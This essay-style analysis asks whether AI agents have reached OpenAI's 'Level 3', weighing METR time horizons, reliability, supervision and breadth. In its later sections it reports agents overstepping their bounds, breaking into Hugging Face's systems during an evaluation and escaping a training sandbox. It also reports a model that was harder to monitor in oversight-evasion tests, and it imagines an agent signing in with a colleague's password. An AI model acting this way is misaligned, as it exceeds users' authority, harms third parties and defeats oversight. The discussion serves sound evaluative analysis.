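A third objection, which weakens his ratios the most, is that some real tasks are impossible. People ask agents for things that nobody could deliver, because a file is missing or the idea was wrong. METR's tasks mostly exclude such cases, since a person has usually completed each one. The invented system above has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. If 19% of requests were impossible, its 80% horizon would drop to about 15 minutes, but its 50% horizon would only drop to about 23 hours, even though its ability had not changed.

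So it is fairer to compare the two kinds of work at a 50% success rate, where the gap is smaller but remains. The hypothetical system should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, or 73% if 19% of requests were impossible. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of about that length without help. Part of the shortfall may come from tasks that needed a decision only the researcher could make, and part from errors in the estimates of human time. But if Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours and the unaided horizon inside OpenAI is at most about 4 hours, the benchmark horizon is still at least about ten times as long.

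Naam also found that between June and October the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. A change in the requests might explain this. OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work, and if they assign harder jobs as soon as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. A fixed share of impossible requests wouldn't explain the slow growth, because under METR's formula the 80% horizon would still double whenever the 50% horizon did.

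Naam is probably right that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate the length of real jobs that agents can do alone. A tenfold overstatement is much easier to defend than a hundredfold one.

### Runs that last for days by the clock

There is much less evidence on run time. METR's horizons don't measure how long the AI system takes, and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is a total rather than the length of a single run. Most of the remaining evidence is OpenAI's own claims about Codex. To judge a run of several days, an outsider would need to know the task, how often a person stepped in, how much of the time the agent spent waiting, and how good the result was.

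Long runs may be rare partly because agents seldom need that long to finish a task. The research agent that Beutler described can do a day's human work in half an hour. At that speed, a 40-hour week of work takes two and a half hours, and an agent running for three days would be attempting more than half a year of human work, far beyond any horizon METR has measured.

An agent is more likely to last for days on a job that is mostly waiting, such as checking every hour whether a long training run has gone wrong.

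## Why do people disagree over whether Level 3 was reached?

People who disagree about whether Level 3 was reached often agree about what agents can do but differ over what the level requires. OpenAI hasn't settled the question by announcing that it reached the level. Several well-known denials also date from 2025 and concern systems much weaker than current ones.

### OpenAI's own position

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly that it has reached Level 3. The closest it has come is a talk by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in London on 5 March 2025. A Chinese-language account, Wenxuecity's *OpenAI首席财务官Sarah Friar探讨了通往AGI* (2025), opens by claiming that OpenAI had reached the third stage, but that is the writer's wording, not a quotation from Friar. According to that account, she matched chatbots to 2023, reasoning to 2024 and agents to 2025. She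 counted deep research and Operator as existing agents and said a software-engineering agent would follow.

Friar also saw early signs of Level 4. She said academics were finding that "models are coming out with novel things in their field", according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI's Sarah Friar on the investment needed to advance AI*. She seems to have treated each level as a period that begins when the first products of its kind appear, so nobody would ever have to announce that a level is complete.

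The terms Altman uses have also changed. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", as Sun (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*. He had earlier offered the five levels as something more specific, but at a later event for business customers he divided OpenAI's products into three phases instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*, these were chat, agents such as Codex, and "constantly running proactive AI", which he expected next. Both sides could cite this scheme. Its second phase, agents, is something OpenAI already sells, but an AI that works in the background all the time sounds closer to Bloomberg's "several days" than most of the agents on sale.

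In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. The company called it its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Perplexity can't settle the dispute over Level 3, because a model might predict text very well and still lose track of a task that takes several days, such as booking a trip.

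OpenAI used its boldest language when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and takes this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

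Brockman did not name a level. If OpenAI had AGI as its charter defines it, it would presumably have reached Level 3, because a system that outperforms people at most valuable work would have to manage jobs that last for days. But if AGI is a spiritual concept, having it doesn't imply that OpenAI reached Level 3.

### Did the first agents count?

Outlets such as TokenRing dated Level 3 to Operator's launch. The simplest argument for this date is that Operator took actions, which was all OpenAI's one-line definition required.

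This definition is too broad. ChatGPT could already search the web and run code in July 2024, when OpenAI's leaders placed the company at Level 1. Even if the levels are cumulative, and no agent counted until o1 supplied the reasoning for Level 2, Level 3 would have arrived as soon as o1 could call a function. Weil had promised that feature for the end of 2024, but Altman was still calling Operator "the beginning of our step" in January 2025.

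Not all early readers interpreted Level 3 loosely. In July 2024, Manheim took it to mean working independently for multiple days. He noted that developers were already building agents meant to do "several days of human work without specific supervision", and that these agents were failing.

The early date is easier to defend as the start of Level 3 than as its completion. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point by comparing Brockman's "AGI era" to the smartphone era, which began with a phone that lacked some features of today's phones. Operator could likewise have begun Level 3 even though it managed only a few minutes of work at a time.

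### Reliability and the "year of agents"

Altman had forecast that agents might join the workforce in 2025. That January, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted that agents would be endlessly hyped but remain far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. In October, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect a decade of agents rather than a year. He meant agents that people could employ like interns. He said the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough for that, used computers badly, and didn't remember what people taught them.

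A sponsor also conceded in a message in Semafor that the expected year of agents "wasn't quite" that, because few organizations had managed to use agents across their core operations. This is weak evidence because it comes from an advertiser and because companies can be slow to adopt tools that work.

Marcus and Karpathy were largely right about 2025, but they were not judging the agents of late 2026. Those agents have a time horizon of about a working week on software tasks, up from about five hours in January. They also do about as well as people on short computer tasks, so much of Karpathy's complaint about computer use no longer applies.

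His complaint about memory may have lasted better. Altman acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-5 couldn't learn continuously on its own, according to Sun. Newer products work around this by saving files and conversations. If the researcher tells her agent on Monday that she never takes overnight flights, a saved note can stop it from booking one on Thursday. Notes are probably worse at capturing the sense of her preferences that a human assistant develops over a few months.

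Marcus has also objected that long time horizons hold only at low success rates. The hypothetical system with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would fail about half of its week-long tasks, and few people would keep an assistant who did that. At 99% success, its horizon is only about 12 minutes.

The best reply is that reliability will come later. As long as the curve keeps its slope, the horizon at every success rate grows at the same pace. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the hypothetical system's 80% horizon would take about eight months (2.3 doublings) to grow from 8 hours to 40. Its 99% horizon would take a little over two years (7.7 doublings) to reach 40 hours. This second estimate is rough, because METR has far too few long tasks to check a 99% horizon. It does suggest that even if the ability is already here and reliability will follow, the wait could be long.

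How much a failure matters also depends on how easily the user can detect it. Suppose a job would take her 40 hours, the agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes her two hours. Trying the agent first takes her 22 hours on average, because half the time she must still do the job herself, so it saves her 18. Programmers are often in this position, since they can run tests. With a visa application, she might not discover a mistake until she reaches the border. An agent that fails half the time can therefore be well worth using even if she can't leave it unsupervised.

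### Does supervision disqualify an agent?

Most long jobs in late 2026 would fail TIME's strict test, which requires agents to work without human intervention. OpenAI itself wrote in September that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on more complex tasks.

However, people also steer human assistants. A new employee with a week-long project will ask questions and get corrections on a draft, and her colleagues will still say she did the project. Altman's description of Level 3 included agents that ask for help.

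This reply works for only some interventions. A fair test is whether a competent human assistant would have needed the same help. She would have to ask which of two hotels her employer prefers, but she shouldn't need to be reminded that the conference starts on Tuesday. OpenAI's published intervention figures count both kinds together, so they can't show how far its agents fall short of a good assistant.

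Approvals are harder to classify, because a company may require them even for an agent that could manage without. A bank clerk may need a manager's signature above a certain sum, however good her judgment. Such approvals count against an agent if Level 3 depends on what its maker lets it do, but not if it depends on what the agent can do. Bloomberg described Level 3 as systems that "can" spend several days taking actions, which suggests that ability is what matters. But OpenAI introduced approvals partly to catch its agents' mistakes, so they are also some evidence about ability.

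The comparison with human assistants also holds only if the person in charge can see what the assistant did. According to Fried, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. A user who sees only the finished bookings can check the result but not how the agent got it.

### Acting with the user's authority

Whether an agent acts on a user's behalf depends partly on what the user has permitted. A lawyer who settles a case against her client's instructions has exceeded her authority, even if she worked on the case for days. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond their assigned bounds during an evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

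Completing long tasks and acting as the user would want are separate requirements. Suppose the visa office has no free appointments, so the agent finds a colleague's password in the researcher's email, signs in as him and takes his appointment. The researcher gets her visa and the trip goes well. A program that scored only the result would record a success, even though she would never have agreed to what the agent did. Another agent might follow its instructions perfectly but be unable to do anything harder than buy a ticket.

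Greater ability can make this problem worse. A strong agent may get past an obstacle that would usually stop a weak one, using a method nobody thought to forbid. A job that lasts for days also brings more situations that the user's original instructions didn't cover.

OpenAI made the connection at Astra's launch, when Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company had taken particular care to teach the model to "stay in bounds of what the user intended". The July agents were being tested rather than working for customers, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a released product oversteps. But according to Constantin, OpenAI still had the problem internally in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

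### How broad does an agent have to be?

On the day of Astra's launch, Siegler asked how AGI could be here when his computer still couldn't "get my mom home from the airport". Bauschard wrote the next day that public evidence did not yet show robust human-level intelligence "across the full range of real life". In an episode recorded on 3 July, before Astra came out, the podcaster Robert Wiblin called the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He thought the best attempts to measure that gap included a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

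Siegler's errand might take a person half an hour, far less than several days, but it is hard in other ways. The flight may be late, his mother may not answer her phone, and the driver may be waiting at the wrong terminal. An agent could do a week's programming and still fail at the errand.

OpenAI's answer is computer use. Brockman argued that it spares developers from writing a separate connector for each program, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. In a launch video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, called the demonstration she saw seamless but staged. TechRepublic also noted that OpenAI had left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work, which would have been better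 evidence than a video.

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. According to Forlini, Astra scored 66% with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a more elaborate set, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Some critics discount the higher score because of the extra tools, but Bauschard replies that people rely on notebooks and calculators too. A user can reasonably count any tools that come with the product, but a high score on unfamiliar puzzles doesn't show that an agent can deal with problems such as a late flight and a missing driver.

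Few people have found out for themselves whether agents can do this work. Forlini noted that using a computer through an agent was still not a mainstream way to work in September 2026. Altman's explanation, according to The Decoder, is that most people don't know how to use AI well and that new ways of working take too much effort to learn. If he is right, low use is poor evidence that agents lack ability. But people may also have tried agents and found them more trouble than they were worth.

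Level 3 may not require breadth. A bookkeeper can spend days acting for a client without being able to do unrelated tasks, such as collecting someone from an airport. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, found that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is a serious complaint about a supposed AGI but hardly one about an agent, since people often hire assistants for work they could do themselves. Lack of breadth is a strong objection to the claim that agents can now take on several days of work for users in general, but a much weaker one if the claim is only that they can do so for programmers.
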